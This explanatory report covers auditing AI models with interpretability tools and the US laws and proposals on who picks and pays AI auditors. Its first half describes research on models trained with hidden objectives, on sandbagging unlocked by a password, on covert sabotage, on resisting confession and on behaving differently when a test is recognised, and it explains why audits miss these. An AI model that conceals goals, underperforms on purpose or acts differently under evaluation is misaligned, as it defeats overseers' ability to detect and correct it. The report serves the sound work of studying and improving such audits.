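The AI safety grades now in use are based on models' answers or developers' documents, and a model with a hidden objective could do well on both. Interpretability evidence, which comes from a model's internal computations, might reveal such an objective. Researchers have tested this by planting flaws in models and asking auditors to find them without telling them what the flaws are.

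### What evidence from inside a model can show

Suppose a certifier suspects that a model favours one drug company's products. The simplest tool for examining the model's internals is a probe, a small classifier trained on the model's activations. If the probe can detect from the activations whether a prompt mentions the company, the model encodes that information. But the model may never use it, so a probe provides evidence of what the model represents but little evidence of why it acts as it does.

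Learned features come from a second network, called a sparse autoencoder, which breaks each activation into a few active parts. Researchers or another AI model then label each part according to the text that activates it. If a feature labelled "drug marketing" is active while the model recommends a medicine, the certifier has a reason to investigate further.

A circuit is a small set of a model's components that researchers propose as the mechanism behind a behaviour. Researchers need to show that these components are enough to produce the behaviour and that removing any of them weakens it.

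Researchers can test what causes a model's answers by changing its activations. In activation patching, a researcher runs the model on one prompt that names the company and another that names a rival, then copies a component's activations from the first run into the second. If the recommendation switches, that component contributes to the choice. In steering, the researcher adds a fixed pattern to the activations and observes how the answers change.

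*Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) collects known weaknesses of interpretability methods. Features learned by an autoencoder can fail to activate on some examples of the concept they represent, and retraining the autoencoder from a different random start can produce different features. Patching results can depend on which prompts the researcher compares.

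Newer tools describe activations in sentences. An activation oracle is a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. A natural language autoencoder (NLA) uses one model to describe an activation and a second to rebuild it from the description. Training rewards descriptions that allow an accurate copy. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) warns that the descriptions sometimes include invented details.

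All these tools are better at showing that something is present than that it is absent. If no "drug marketing" feature ever activates, the model may have no such bias, or the autoencoder may have failed to learn the feature.

### Anthropic's auditing game

In an auditing game, one team trains a model with a known flaw and other teams investigate it without being told what the flaw is. In 2025 Anthropic gave four teams of researchers a model whose hidden objective was to do whatever the automated scoring used in its training would favour. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams found the objective. With only four teams, the true success rate could be from about 20 to 99 per cent.

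People can't play the same game twice because they know the answer after the first time. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, published in July 2025, therefore used AI agents as auditors. An agent that could chat with the model, search its training data and use interpretability tools found the objective in 13 per cent of attempts. Agents tended to fixate on an early idea, and pooling findings from many runs raised the rate to 42 per cent. Anthropic had used this game to develop the agents, so they might do worse on other models.

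The interpretability tools had helped auditors trace odd behaviour to the training data that caused it, but a certifier may never see that data. In May 2026 Anthropic repeated the test without the training data, on a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 whose hidden motive produced dozens of odd habits, such as putting chocolate into every recipe. An auditor with NLAs, a new interpretability tool, found the motive 12 to 15 per cent of the time, compared with less than 3 per cent for an auditor with other interpretability tools.

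### Concealed flaws and false alarms

The UK AI Security Institute ran a harder game, in which some of the models were sound. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a search for models that deliberately do worse on tests than they could. One team trained two such models, which did badly on some tests unless the prompt contained a password. It also trained three sound models with distracting habits, such as overusing double negatives.

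The auditors had 160 person-hours to read answers, try prompts and use probes designed to detect deception. They judged only one of the five models correctly. They wrongly flagged all three sound models and cleared one of the two sandbaggers.

The probes correctly pointed to one sandbagger across many tests, but the distracting habits also triggered them. In a second phase, the auditors had 80 more hours and could train the models themselves, and they classified two of the five models correctly. Training on a single correct answer restored the sandbaggers' full performance, but it sometimes also improved models that weren't sandbagging. The institute's team had trained its models to hide their ability, so sandbagging that arose by accident might be easier to find. Taylor and colleagues say they had too few models to estimate a detection rate.

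The way an auditor questions a model can also cause false alarms. *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities* (2026) describes an AI auditor that read answers from models that had been prompted not to deny having goals. With this prompt, the auditor rarely concluded that a flaw-free model had no hidden quirk.

Flaws are much easier to find when a model does not hide them. For *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three models to sabotage work at Anthropic and mixed them with two benign ones. An AI agent generated about 2,100 test conversations, and a researcher who reviewed the results correctly identified all five models from behaviour alone within two hours.

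The agent's own summaries and average scores exposed only one of the three saboteurs. Individual conversations contained clear evidence against the other two, including statements of intent to sabotage, but averaging hid it. A grade calculated from those averages would have missed both.

### When internal access helps

Sheshadri and colleagues built a larger test with 56 models, each with one of 14 planted behaviours, such as flattery or a secret preference for Russia's interests. They also trained the models not to confess. An AI agent investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools, and a run counted as a success if any of the agent's ten final guesses was right.

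With chat alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5 per cent of runs. The best tool used no internal evidence. It automatically wrote many passages for the model to continue as plain text, and raised the success rate to 58.0 per cent. Internal tools raised success from 40.2 to 46.9 per cent on the easiest group of models. On models with the strongest training against confession, they lowered it by almost four percentage points, partly because a noisy tool can distract the agent. For instance, models steered towards honesty often admitted to faults they did not have.

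Internal evidence may be more useful when a model's own account is unreliable. In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) trained 720 small models to make yes-or-no decisions by hidden rules. Some models explained their rule honestly, some gave a false explanation and some gave none. An AI agent saw ten of a model's decisions and had to predict others. With honest explanations, prompting the model worked at least as well as any internal tool. When explanations were false or missing, methods that trace how strongly each input affects the decision improved accuracy by 3 to 5 percentage points. Learned features and circuits gave no reliable benefit.

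*How to train your model organism* (2026) similarly reports that, among models with planted clinical biases, audits without internal access succeeded more often when a model mentioned the bias in its written reasoning (correlation 0.79). Such audits are therefore weakest on models that act on a bias without mentioning it.

For simpler models, querying a model without seeing inside it can be enough. Liu and Yang (2026), in *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model through queries*, planted flaws in 24 models that predict the outcome of a stroke from 25 facts about a patient. An AI auditor found the flaw in 69 of 72 runs by querying the models. Seeing the weights of two networks barely improved its description of them. Of the 1,089 problems the auditor reported in checkable form, 60 per cent failed the check. Most of the failures were real irregularities too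 small to count, but 15 per cent of the 1,089 reports described something that was not in the model.

### Planted flaws and natural ones

Success rates from these games apply to real flaws only if planted flaws are about as hard to find as real ones. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) used different methods to plant the same harmless quirks, such as a preference for Italian food, and made sure that each version showed its quirk about equally often. Internal tools still detected the quirks far more easily in some versions than in others. Quirks mixed into normal training, which is more realistic than adding them afterwards, were often among the hardest to detect. Published detection rates may therefore be too high to apply to real flaws.

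Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, tested interpretability tools on behaviour that nobody had planted. In one case, a model misread a line of code in 26 of 30 attempts, but in only 1 of 30 after the researchers renamed two parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b". They tested whether an AI agent could predict the effect of such edits better with access to activation oracles, NLAs or learned features. None of the three improved its predictions over reading the conversation alone, although all three had helped in games with planted flaws.

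This test of explaining ordinary mistakes shows that success in an auditing game may not carry over to other work. It does not show that the tools would fail to find a concealed motive.

### How often auditors would disagree

A developer gains from shopping among certifiers only if the certifiers sometimes reach different verdicts. Sheshadri and colleagues report how often the same agent succeeded with different tools for one planted behaviour, scepticism about AI regulation. If three auditors worked independently at these rates, a developer would need only one of them to miss the flaw to get a clean report.

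| Tool added to ordinary chat | Runs that found the flaw | Chance that at least one of three auditors misses it |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 of 16 | Over 99% |
| Learned features | 8 of 16 | 88% |
| Activation oracle | 14 of 16 | 33% |
| Automated plain-text prompts | 15 of 16 | 18% |

This case was chosen to show tools making a difference, so the gaps will often be smaller in other cases. The runs also come from one AI agent, and human certifiers' results could vary more or less than the agent's did. Still, a developer that knew these figures could improve its chances of a good grade by choosing a certifier that uses favorable methods.

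Experts can disagree about circuits too. Lan and colleagues describe two peer-reviewed studies that reached contradictory conclusions about how a small network performed the same mathematical task. A third study later found that both were partly right, but that their methods differed too much for their results to be compared.

### Grading the interpretability claim itself

In June 2026 Lan and colleagues proposed that researchers develop shared guidelines for auditing interpretability claims. They give the example of a model that flags possible heart attacks from short descriptions of patients. Researchers claim, based on activation patching, to have found the components responsible, and auditors can reproduce their results. But the study measures success only by the probability of the answer "urgent". When the auditors compare the model's scores for "urgent" and "non urgent", several supposedly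 important components have no effect or the opposite effect, so the claim fails even though the rest of the study is sound.

The proposal includes a checklist for claims that a circuit is minimal, meaning that it has no unnecessary parts. A language model reads a written explanation and marks each item. The paper gives a scorecard for a simple example.

| Evidence the checklist looks for | Result in the example |
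|---|---|
| The explanation claims a minimal circuit | Yes |
| The circuit is enough to produce the behaviour | Yes |
| Its parts are necessary | Yes |
| It is small | Yes |
| The result holds on new data | Yes |
| The examples are not hand-picked | Yes |
| Interventions confirm the cause | Yes |
| The researchers compared the result with a meaningless baseline | Yes |
| Different random starts give the same result | No |
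| The researchers explored equally good alternatives when removing parts | No |

The language model reads just the explanation, so it can check only what the researchers say they did. The faulty measure in the heart attack example could therefore pass all ten items.

Lan and colleagues also sketch letter grades from A to E, based on a score for how close a circuit is to minimal, with cut-offs from 0.95 down to 0.60. An A would mean that the circuit had few unnecessary parts, not that the model was safe, so even a circuit for deceiving users could get one. If a certificate printed this letter beside a safety grade, buyers could easily confuse the two.

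### Models that recognise a test

A certifier can measure a model's behaviour in tests accurately and still be wrong about how it will behave in use. According to Anthropic, NLA descriptions showed signs that Claude recognised a test on 26 per cent of the problems in a popular coding benchmark. The figure was 16 per cent in a test of destructive actions, where Claude never openly mentioned being tested, and under 1 per cent in a sample of real conversations.

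Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and colleagues (2026), in *The Evaluation Differential*, argue that the important question is whether a model behaves differently in tests than in ordinary use. They define the evaluation differential as the rate of a behaviour under test-like conditions minus its rate in ordinary use. Suppose a model schemes in 5 per cent of tests, the safety limit is 10 per cent, and other evidence puts the differential at minus 20 percentage points. The model then schemes in 25 per cent of ordinary use, so a certifier relying on the test would pass a model that schemes at two and a half times the limit.

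Averaging more results doesn't solve this. If an audit uses equal numbers of obvious tests and ordinary-looking tasks, a model that misbehaves in none of the obvious tests and 20 per cent of the ordinary-looking tasks has the same average as one that misbehaves in 10 per cent of both. The auditor has to report the two rates separately.

Some direct evidence indicates that recognising a test affects a model's behaviour. Vishwarupe and colleagues discuss work by OpenAI and Apollo Research in which covert misbehaviour rose when researchers suppressed a model's reasoning about being tested and fell when they introduced such reasoning.

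Vishwarupe and colleagues want outside audits to rely first on behaviour, because safety claims are about what a model does. An auditor can give a model the same task once as an obvious test and once as ordinary work, then remove the clues that it is a test one at a time to see which ones affect the model's behaviour. This requires only ordinary access to the model, whereas outsiders would need the developer's cooperation for audits that depended mainly on internal evidence. Internal signs that a model recognised a test also don't prove that it would otherwise have acted differently.

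Ordinary use is hard to imitate convincingly because a model may notice clues that people miss. Some tasks, such as competition problems, exist only as tests. Where no fair comparison is possible, Vishwarupe and colleagues say the auditor should call the claim about ordinary use undetermined, but a scale from Poor to Excellent has no grade for that result.

### What a letter would hide

Suppose a certifier grades a model Good partly because an audit found no hidden objective. The strength of that evidence depends on how often the audit detects hidden objectives that exist. If a tenth of submitted models have a hidden objective, and the audit never flags a model without one, the detection rates above imply very different risks that a model that passes still has one.

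| Audit that found nothing | Source of detection rate | Planted flaws it finds | Remaining chance of a hidden objective |
|---|---|---|---|
| One agent, chat only | Sheshadri and colleagues | 35.5% | 6.7% |
| One agent, automated plain-text prompts | Sheshadri and colleagues | 58.0% | 4.5% |
| One agent, internal tools and training data | Anthropic | 13% | 8.8% |
| Many agents pooled, same access | Anthropic | 42% | 6.1% |
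| Auditor with NLAs, no training data | Anthropic | 12–15% | 8.6–8.9% |

These rates come from different models and flaws, so the table can't be used to rank the methods. But all five audits would lead to the same sentence on a certificate, even though the third reduced the risk only from 10 to 8.8 per cent.

False alarms make a clean result even less reassuring. If the pooled audit also wrongly flagged half of the sound models, the remaining risk among the models it cleared would be 11.4 per cent, higher than before the audit. Sheshadri and colleagues' test can't measure the false-alarm rate, because every model in it had a planted behaviour and the agent always had to make ten guesses.

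The letter grade would also not show what the auditors examined. Several of the internal tools in that test read activations from 50 general prompts at a single layer. One planted behaviour was to give only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic, and none of the internal tools helped the agent find it. A similar audit could miss a model that treated one hospital's staff differently.

Brundage and colleagues want audit reports to state their scope, assurance level and reasoning along with their conclusions. For this claim, auditors could report that they spent 160 hours on a named version, with access to activations but not training data. They could add that the same methods had found 42 of 100 planted flaws and wrongly flagged 5 of 50 sound models. A buyer could then judge how much to trust the clean result.

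### Whether the evidence is ready for certification

Anthropic already uses NLAs, including in its pre-release audits of Claude Mythos Preview and Claude Opus 4.6. In one case, NLA descriptions indicated that a model cheating on a training task was considering how to avoid detection. Anthropic's researchers look for themes that recur across many descriptions and try to confirm them by other methods. Lan and colleagues say that waiting for the field to mature would make its standards harder to organise, but that nobody should rely on an auditing system until people have tested and refined it in practice.

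The false alarms in the sandbagging game and the tools' failure to help with natural behaviour support the opposite view. A developer's safety team can treat an uncertain finding as a lead and keep investigating, but a certifier has to publish a verdict that others will rely on.

The evidence better supports using internal findings to lower a grade than using clean results to raise one. If an NLA suggests a hidden motive and the certifier then shows the resulting behaviour in ordinary-looking tasks, the finding no longer depends on the NLA's reliability. The value of a clean result depends entirely on how often the tools miss flaws, and nobody yet knows that rate for natural flaws. A certifier that used this evidence only to lower grades would also give developers less reason to seek out auditors with weak tools. But developers would then have nothing to gain from opening their models' internals,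 so a voluntary scheme would probably collect very little of this evidence.

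## AI audit laws and proposals: who chooses and pays the auditor

Unlike a voluntary scheme, a law can force a developer to open its files to an auditor. In July 2026 Illinois became the first US state to require annual outside audits of the largest AI developers. California's governor signed two laws on AI auditors on 9 September, but neither requires a developer to hire one. Connecticut will run a pilot from 2027, Virginia is studying the idea, and a bill in Congress, the FRONTIER Act, would require audits nationally. None of these measures stops a developer from choosing and paying its own auditor.

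### Illinois: compulsory audits of the developer's own promises

The audit rule in the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) applies to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train models using more than 10²⁶ calculations. Each must publish a framework explaining how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks, such as a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage. From January 2028, each must also hire an outside auditor every year to check whether it has complied with these requirements.

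The developer chooses the auditor and may pay it. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the result. These rules prevent a developer from openly paying for a pass, but an auditor may still be lenient in the hope of being hired again. If an audit costs $1 million a year and a lenient auditor can expect to keep the job for eight years, $7 million of future fees may depend on this year's report.

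The audit also measures the developer against a standard the developer wrote. The act lists ten topics for the framework but sets no acceptable level of risk. Suppose one company promises to withhold any model that gives dangerous help in more than 1 per cent of weapons tests, and another sets its limit at 10 per cent. If both keep their promises, both pass. The first company can later raise its limit to 10 per cent if it publishes the change and a justification within 30 days. A pass would then cover more dangerous models than before, even though no auditor had relaxed its checks. Readers could at least see the change, whereas investors in CDOs could not see when S&P departed from its own model.

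Illinois has the strictest publication rules. Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and describe and justify the redactions. The report must state whether the developer "substantially complied", explain any important failures, and describe the auditor's methods and conflicts of interest. The developer therefore can't keep a bad report private, as a bond issuer can with an unwelcome preliminary rating.

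The duty to publish begins only when the developer receives a report, and the audit provisions don't cover audits that end early. A developer that learned an audit was going badly could dismiss the auditor before receiving a report, hire another and publish only the second firm's report. US listed companies must tell investors within days when they change auditors, and must disclose certain disagreements with the former auditor. A similar rule for AI developers would close much of this gap at little cost.

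Nobody licenses the auditors. The CPA Practice Advisor column *Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers. Who Will Do It?* notes that the Illinois act requires auditors to be competent and independent but creates no registry or disciplinary board. Only the state's Attorney General can enforce the act, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*. A $1 million penalty is 0.2 per cent of annual revenue for a company that takes in $500 million.

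### California: rules for auditors, but no duty to hire one

An earlier version of SB 53, California's 2025 law on frontier AI, required annual audits, but legislators removed the requirement. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026) quotes business groups that called the AI auditing ecosystem "virtually non-existent" and wanted rules on auditors' credentials and conduct. The committee concluded that the lack of such rules was the main obstacle to compulsory audits. Governor Newsom has signed two laws meant to supply them (Fox-Sowell, *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors*, 2026).

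SB 813 gives the state's Government Operations Agency until January 2028 to write criteria for approving independent verification organizations (IVOs), private bodies with proven expertise in assessing AI risks. The signed text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), lets an IVO take payment from the company it assesses at "reasonable market rates", as long as the fee doesn't depend on the result. Each IVO must report every year on its methods and any funding changes that affect its independence. The agency must also write procedures for suspending an IVO, for example over a conflict of interest or a misleading report.

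The state Senate gave SB 813 final approval on 30 August 2026 by 37 votes to none. AI Frontiers' *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, an essay by the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI) published that month, incorrectly reported that the bill had failed. The final bill dropped the liability shield that the essay criticised. Under the 2025 version, summarised in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), courts would have presumed that a developer took reasonable care if a state-approved body had certified its model at the time of the injury. The injured person would have had to prove otherwise.

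Under the signed law, the fact that an audit took place is "relevant to, but not conclusive of, the action". This wording applies whatever the audit found, so a developer could cite the audit as a sign of care, while a patient's lawyer could use it to show that the developer knew about a fault.

Removing the presumption should also give developers less reason to shop for a lenient auditor. If a developer expects lawsuits to cost it $100 million, a certificate that halves that cost is worth $50 million, while one that is only another piece of evidence and saves 5 per cent is worth $5 million. Nobody yet knows how much weight juries will give these audits.

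The June 2026 version of the bill came close to creating grades. It had two tiers, a minimum compliance standard and an "advanced safety standard" for systems that substantially exceeded the minimum. The Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, liked the upper tier because it gave careful developers a credible way to stand out. TechNet, a trade association, objected that California's own definition of exceeding compliance would add to a patchwork of state rules. The California Chamber of Commerce doubted that the seven-member commission that would write the standards could know enough about every industry. The signed law has neither the tiers nor the commission.

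The companion law, AB 1405, regulates the auditors. From January 2029, only auditors on a state register may sell "covered" audits, which CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) defines as audits of the internal controls a company needs to comply with state law. A firm that only graded the safety of models for hospitals would probably fall outside this definition and not need to register.

Registered auditors may not assess their own work, or assign anyone who worked for the developer in the previous 12 months and had a material role in the subject of the audit. They also may not discuss a job with the developer while working on the audit. An earlier version of the bill banned them from joining the developer for a year afterwards. The signed version lets them negotiate a job as soon as the audit ends, so the prospect of employment could still influence the report.

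Under AB 1405, the auditor gives its report to the developer, and nobody is required to publish it. The report must list its limitations, including important gaps in the auditor's access, so a reader could learn from it much of what an assurance level would show. But the developer can keep an unfavorable report private and hire another auditor.

The agency may investigate an auditor after receiving a complaint and can remove it from the register. The Gujarat trial repeated a sample of audits, but the law doesn't require this, so the agency will depend on people noticing problems. Outsiders will rarely notice that a report is lenient if they can't read it. The law protects an auditor's employees if they report misconduct, and they may be the most useful source of complaints. Licensed accountants can satisfy the independence rules by following their profession's standards, and complaints against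 them go to the state accountancy board.

Illinois will therefore have mandatory, published audits by unlicensed auditors, while California will have registered auditors whose reports can stay private. Combining the two would leave fewer gaps than either alone, although developers would still choose and pay their auditors.

### Connecticut, Virginia and the FRONTIER Act

Connecticut's legislature created its pilot in a broad AI law, SB 5, then replaced the pilot's wording through a consumer protection act. According to the Connecticut Office of Legislative Research's *OLR Bill Analysis sHB 5222* (2026), the final version allows the state's consumer protection department, from October 2027 to March 2031, to approve up to five independent verification organizations (IVOs) to verify AI models. The analysis mentions no rule on who pays them.

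Each applicant proposes its own definition of acceptable risk and ways to measure it. The department could therefore approve five bodies with five different standards, and a developer could choose the easiest. A model would be verified or not, with no grades in between. Each IVO must reassess a model after a material change, such as new training data or a new use, which should help keep certificates up to date. Participation must be "transparent to the public", but it is unclear whether this covers refused or abandoned verifications.

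In court, a developer may use verification as evidence only against private claims for injury or property damage, not against the state, and only if the harm is one the IVO had approval to assess. The developer loses this right if it behaved recklessly, misled the IVO or failed to make a required correction.

The department can withdraw an IVO's approval if a verified model causes the kind of harm that verification was supposed to prevent, and a serious weakness in the IVO's methods was the cause. This gives IVOs a reason to be strict, but such harms may be too rare to show which IVOs are strict. The department must evaluate the pilot by the end of 2028, 15 months after it starts, and the Connecticut General Assembly's *Public Act No. 26-100* (2026) requires a University of Connecticut institute to report the results a month later. If each model verified by a lax IVO had a 4 per cent chance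 per year of causing harm that someone traced back to it, and each model verified by a strict IVO had a 1 per cent chance, many lax IVOs would go undetected. With ten models each, all verified on the first day, the lax IVO would have a 60 per cent chance of reaching the end of 2028 without any such harm, compared with 88 per cent for the strict one. Testing IVOs on models with deliberately planted faults would distinguish the two much sooner.

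Virginia's HB 797 only directs a legislative commission to recommend how the state should license IVOs. The Transparency Coalition expects lawmakers to consider a bill in early 2027, according to its article *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*. The coalition advised legislators on several of these measures, so it has an interest in their success.

The FRONTIER Act, a federal bill, would require the largest developers to hire licensed IVOs, which would report to federal overseers. Members introduced it in the House in July 2026, after a discussion draft called the Great American AI Act. Under the draft, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, audits would take place twice a year, and a federal centre would license the IVOs, set conflict-of-interest rules and receive the results. The centre would publish only aggregate findings,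 so a hospital would not learn which developer had done badly. The bill may differ from the draft on these points. It had not become law as of December 2026 and will lapse if Congress doesn't pass it before the current term ends in early January.

A federal law could also displace the Illinois audits. Illinois must designate federal rules that are at least substantially equivalent to its own, and a developer may then comply with the federal rules instead. The confidentiality of federal reports might therefore matter even in Illinois, which has the strictest publication rule of any state.

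| | Illinois SB 315 | California SB 813 and AB 1405 | Connecticut pilot | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Status in December 2026 | Signed; audits start in 2028 | Signed; IVO criteria due by 2028, auditor register by 2029 | Passed; starts October 2027 | House bill, not law |
| Who selects the auditor? | Developer | Developer, if it wants an audit | Developer, from up to five IVOs | Developer, from licensed IVOs |
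| Who pays? | Developer | Developer may pay | Not specified | Probably the developer |
| What does a pass earn in law? | No special protection | An audit counts as evidence but is not conclusive | Evidence in some private lawsuits | Unclear |
| Must failures be public? | Yes, in a redacted report | No | Unclear | Aggregate findings only, in the June draft |
| Must abandoned audits be public? | No rule | No rule | Unclear | Unclear |
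| Who checks the auditor? | No licensing body | State agency or accountancy board | Consumer protection department | Federal licensing centre |
| Form of the result | Whether the developer substantially complied, with findings | Written findings | Verified or not | Findings on compliance and adequacy |

None of these measures creates a scale such as Fair, Good and Excellent. Private certifiers may still sell graded ratings, and the more a purchasing officer or court relies on them, the more developers will want the top grade.

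### Competing licensed verifiers

The IVO model comes from legal scholar Gillian Hadfield's proposal for "regulatory markets", in which developers must hire licensed private regulators. Policy writer Dean Ball has argued for a version he calls "private governance", which he compares to bank supervision. The nonprofit Fathom turned that version into model legislation and sponsored SB 813.

Supporters argue that government agencies understand frontier models less well than developers do, and that rules written into law soon go out of date. Private verifiers would work more closely with the technology and could update their tests without waiting for a legislature, and competition would push them to improve.

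The AI Frontiers essay replies that developers would usually select and pay the verifiers, which gives the verifiers a financial reason to keep standards low. Competition could strengthen that incentive, as it did among New York's emissions-testing garages.

Licensing verifiers limits how far their standards can fall. Suppose three verifiers catch 60, 75 and 90 per cent of serious hidden faults, and the government licenses any that catch at least 60 per cent. A developer that suspects a fault will prefer the first verifier, which would miss it 40 per cent of the time. If the developer could try all three in secret, and their mistakes were independent, it would have about a 60 per cent chance of getting at least one pass. If the minimum were 85 per cent, only the strictest verifier would qualify, and the chance of a pass would fall to 10 per cent.

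The design therefore works best when the government sets a demanding minimum and can tell whether verifiers meet it. But supporters want private verifiers because they doubt that the government has this expertise. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) adds that it is "notoriously difficult" to build evaluations that measure what assessors intend. A government that can't measure safety reliably would struggle to license verifiers by their results. Licensing stops verifiers from attracting developers with standards below the minimum, but developers can still shop for lenient verifiers above it.

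### A clearinghouse that assigns auditors

The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a federal clearinghouse that would assign an auditor to each audit instead of letting developers choose. The clearinghouse would accredit private auditors and pay for audits with fees from developers who opt in. The federation argues that private auditors should do the technical work under public oversight because recent Supreme Court decisions have exposed federal agencies to more political influence.

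The plan assigns auditors, so developers can't shop for one, and auditors can't win the next job by pleasing the developer, which removes much of the motive for catering. Anthropic has also called for government or pooled funding to keep evaluators financially independent of any one developer. Its support is notable because it would be among the companies audited, though it has not necessarily endorsed neutral assignment.

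The opt-in fee is the weak point. If six developers each pay $2 million a year, one that dislikes its results can threaten to leave and take away a sixth of the clearinghouse's income. An auditor with only two clients would feel more pressure, but the clearinghouse decides which auditors keep their accreditation. A compulsory fee would remove the threat. A rule that courts or government buyers accept only assigned audits would also remove it, because leaving would then hurt the developer more than the clearinghouse.

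A developer could also buy a second certificate from a firm outside the scheme and advertise the better of the two. Senator Franken's plan for bond ratings would have left the same loophole open. The clearinghouse would be a federal body, so its decisions about accreditation and assignment could be subject to the political influence that worries the federation.

### An auditor of auditors

Another approach lets developers choose their auditors but checks the auditors' work. Miles Brundage, the first-named author of *Frontier AI Auditing*, founded the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), which works on standards and policy for AI audits but doesn't sell them. Such an organisation could inspect the firms that do. It might regrade the evidence from a sample of finished audits without seeing the original verdicts, and rerun any reproducible tests.

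Financial auditing offers a precedent for inspecting AI auditors. After the Enron scandal, Congress created a board to inspect the auditors of listed companies, though the companies still choose and pay those auditors. The board gets most of its income from fees that companies must pay even if they are unhappy with it. A private institute such as AVERI depends on its funders and can't force an auditor to open its files.

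Inspection is a good defence against catering, because an auditor that ignored its own test results would leave evidence in its audit file. It does little about shopping if inspectors see only finished audits. A developer could drop two honest auditors and publish a third's report, and the third auditor's file might look sound. Requiring auditors to register every engagement on the day it begins would let inspectors ask what happened to the first two. Inspection also can't settle judgments for which there is no agreed measure, such as what a pattern in a model's activations means.

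### Insurance that puts the assessor's money at risk

The LawAI essay proposes replacing developer-paid verification with compulsory liability insurance. A certifier usually keeps its fee even if it misjudges a model, but an insurer may have to pay for the resulting harm, so it has a reason to investigate properly and to charge more for a dangerous model. The insurer could hire auditors itself, and they would then work for the party that loses money if their report is too lenient.

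Developers would still shop around, but for the lowest premium. Suppose a model's true expected harm is $30 million a year, and three insurers make honest estimates with a typical error of $10 million. The lowest of the three estimates will average about $21.5 million. The developer will pick the insurer with that estimate, and the insurer will lose money on average unless it raises its price enough to cover the difference. A certifier that wins business by being too optimistic doesn't bear a comparable loss.

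This discipline depends on insurers being able to price the risk, and they have almost no data on catastrophic harm. If a developer has a one in 1,000 chance each year of causing a $10 billion loss, the expected annual cost is $10 million. If the chance is one in 100, the expected cost is $100 million. Five developers operating for five years would have about a 98 per cent chance of no such loss at the lower risk and 78 per cent at the higher one. Insurers could therefore learn very little from several years without a loss about which premium was right, while competition would push them towards the lower one.

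Many AI losses may also occur at once. Car insurers can rely on accidents being mostly unrelated, but one fault in a widely used model could harm the customers of hundreds of companies in the same week. An insurer could collect premiums for years and then be unable to pay the claims. Regulators would have to decide how much capital it should hold, probably using estimates that the insurer helped to produce. German banks underestimated their risks when their own estimates helped set their capital requirements, and US insurers have favoured generous bond ratings that reduce the capital they need.

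Limits on coverage weaken the incentive further. If a policy pays no more than $1 billion, a $10 billion disaster costs the insurer the same as a $1 billion one, so it has no financial reason to prevent the extra $9 billion of harm. Without a limit, many insurers would refuse to sell coverage, and some already exclude AI-related harm. Compulsory insurance would then amount to a ban, unless the government offered coverage itself. US nuclear operators buy private insurance for a first layer of losses and share a second layer among themselves, while federal law caps their total liability. A similar arrangement might give AI developers a reason to watch one another, but victims or taxpayers would bear losses above the cap.

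Insurance looks more promising for frequent, traceable harms, such as a chatbot that gives customers wrong information about refunds. Insurers could learn from claims and correct their prices within a few years. Buyers might learn more from a published price per dollar of cover than from a coarse grade, though the price would also reflect how widely people used the model and how easily they could sue. Premiums will not reflect injuries that nobody can trace to the model, because insurers pay nothing for them.

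These designs can be combined. For instance, a clearinghouse could assign the auditors, insurers could base their prices on the auditors' reports, and inspectors could check those reports.

| Arrangement | Who chooses the assessor? | Who pays? | Inflation it blocks | Inflation it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois audits | Developer | Developer | Fees tied to the result; hiding a finished bad report | Dropping an auditor before it reports; leniency to keep the contract; weaker promises in the framework |
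| California's rules | Developer | Developer may pay | Fees tied to the result; auditors assessing their own work | Shopping with unpublished reports; leniency in hope of a job |
| Connecticut pilot | Developer, from up to five IVOs | Not specified | Certificates that outlast changes to the model | Choosing the easiest of five standards |
| Competing licensed verifiers | Developer | Developer | Standards below the licensed minimum | Shopping and catering above the minimum |
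| Clearinghouse | Clearinghouse | Participating developers, through common fees | Shopping; catering by individual auditors | Threats to leave the scheme; extra certificates from outside it |
| Auditor of auditors | Developer | Developer pays the auditor; fees or donors fund the inspector | Catering that leaves evidence in the files | Shopping through abandoned audits; disputed judgments |
| Compulsory insurance | Developer picks the insurer, which can pick the auditor | Developer, through premiums | Leniency that costs the assessor nothing | Underpriced rare disasters; harm above the policy limit; harm nobody can trace |
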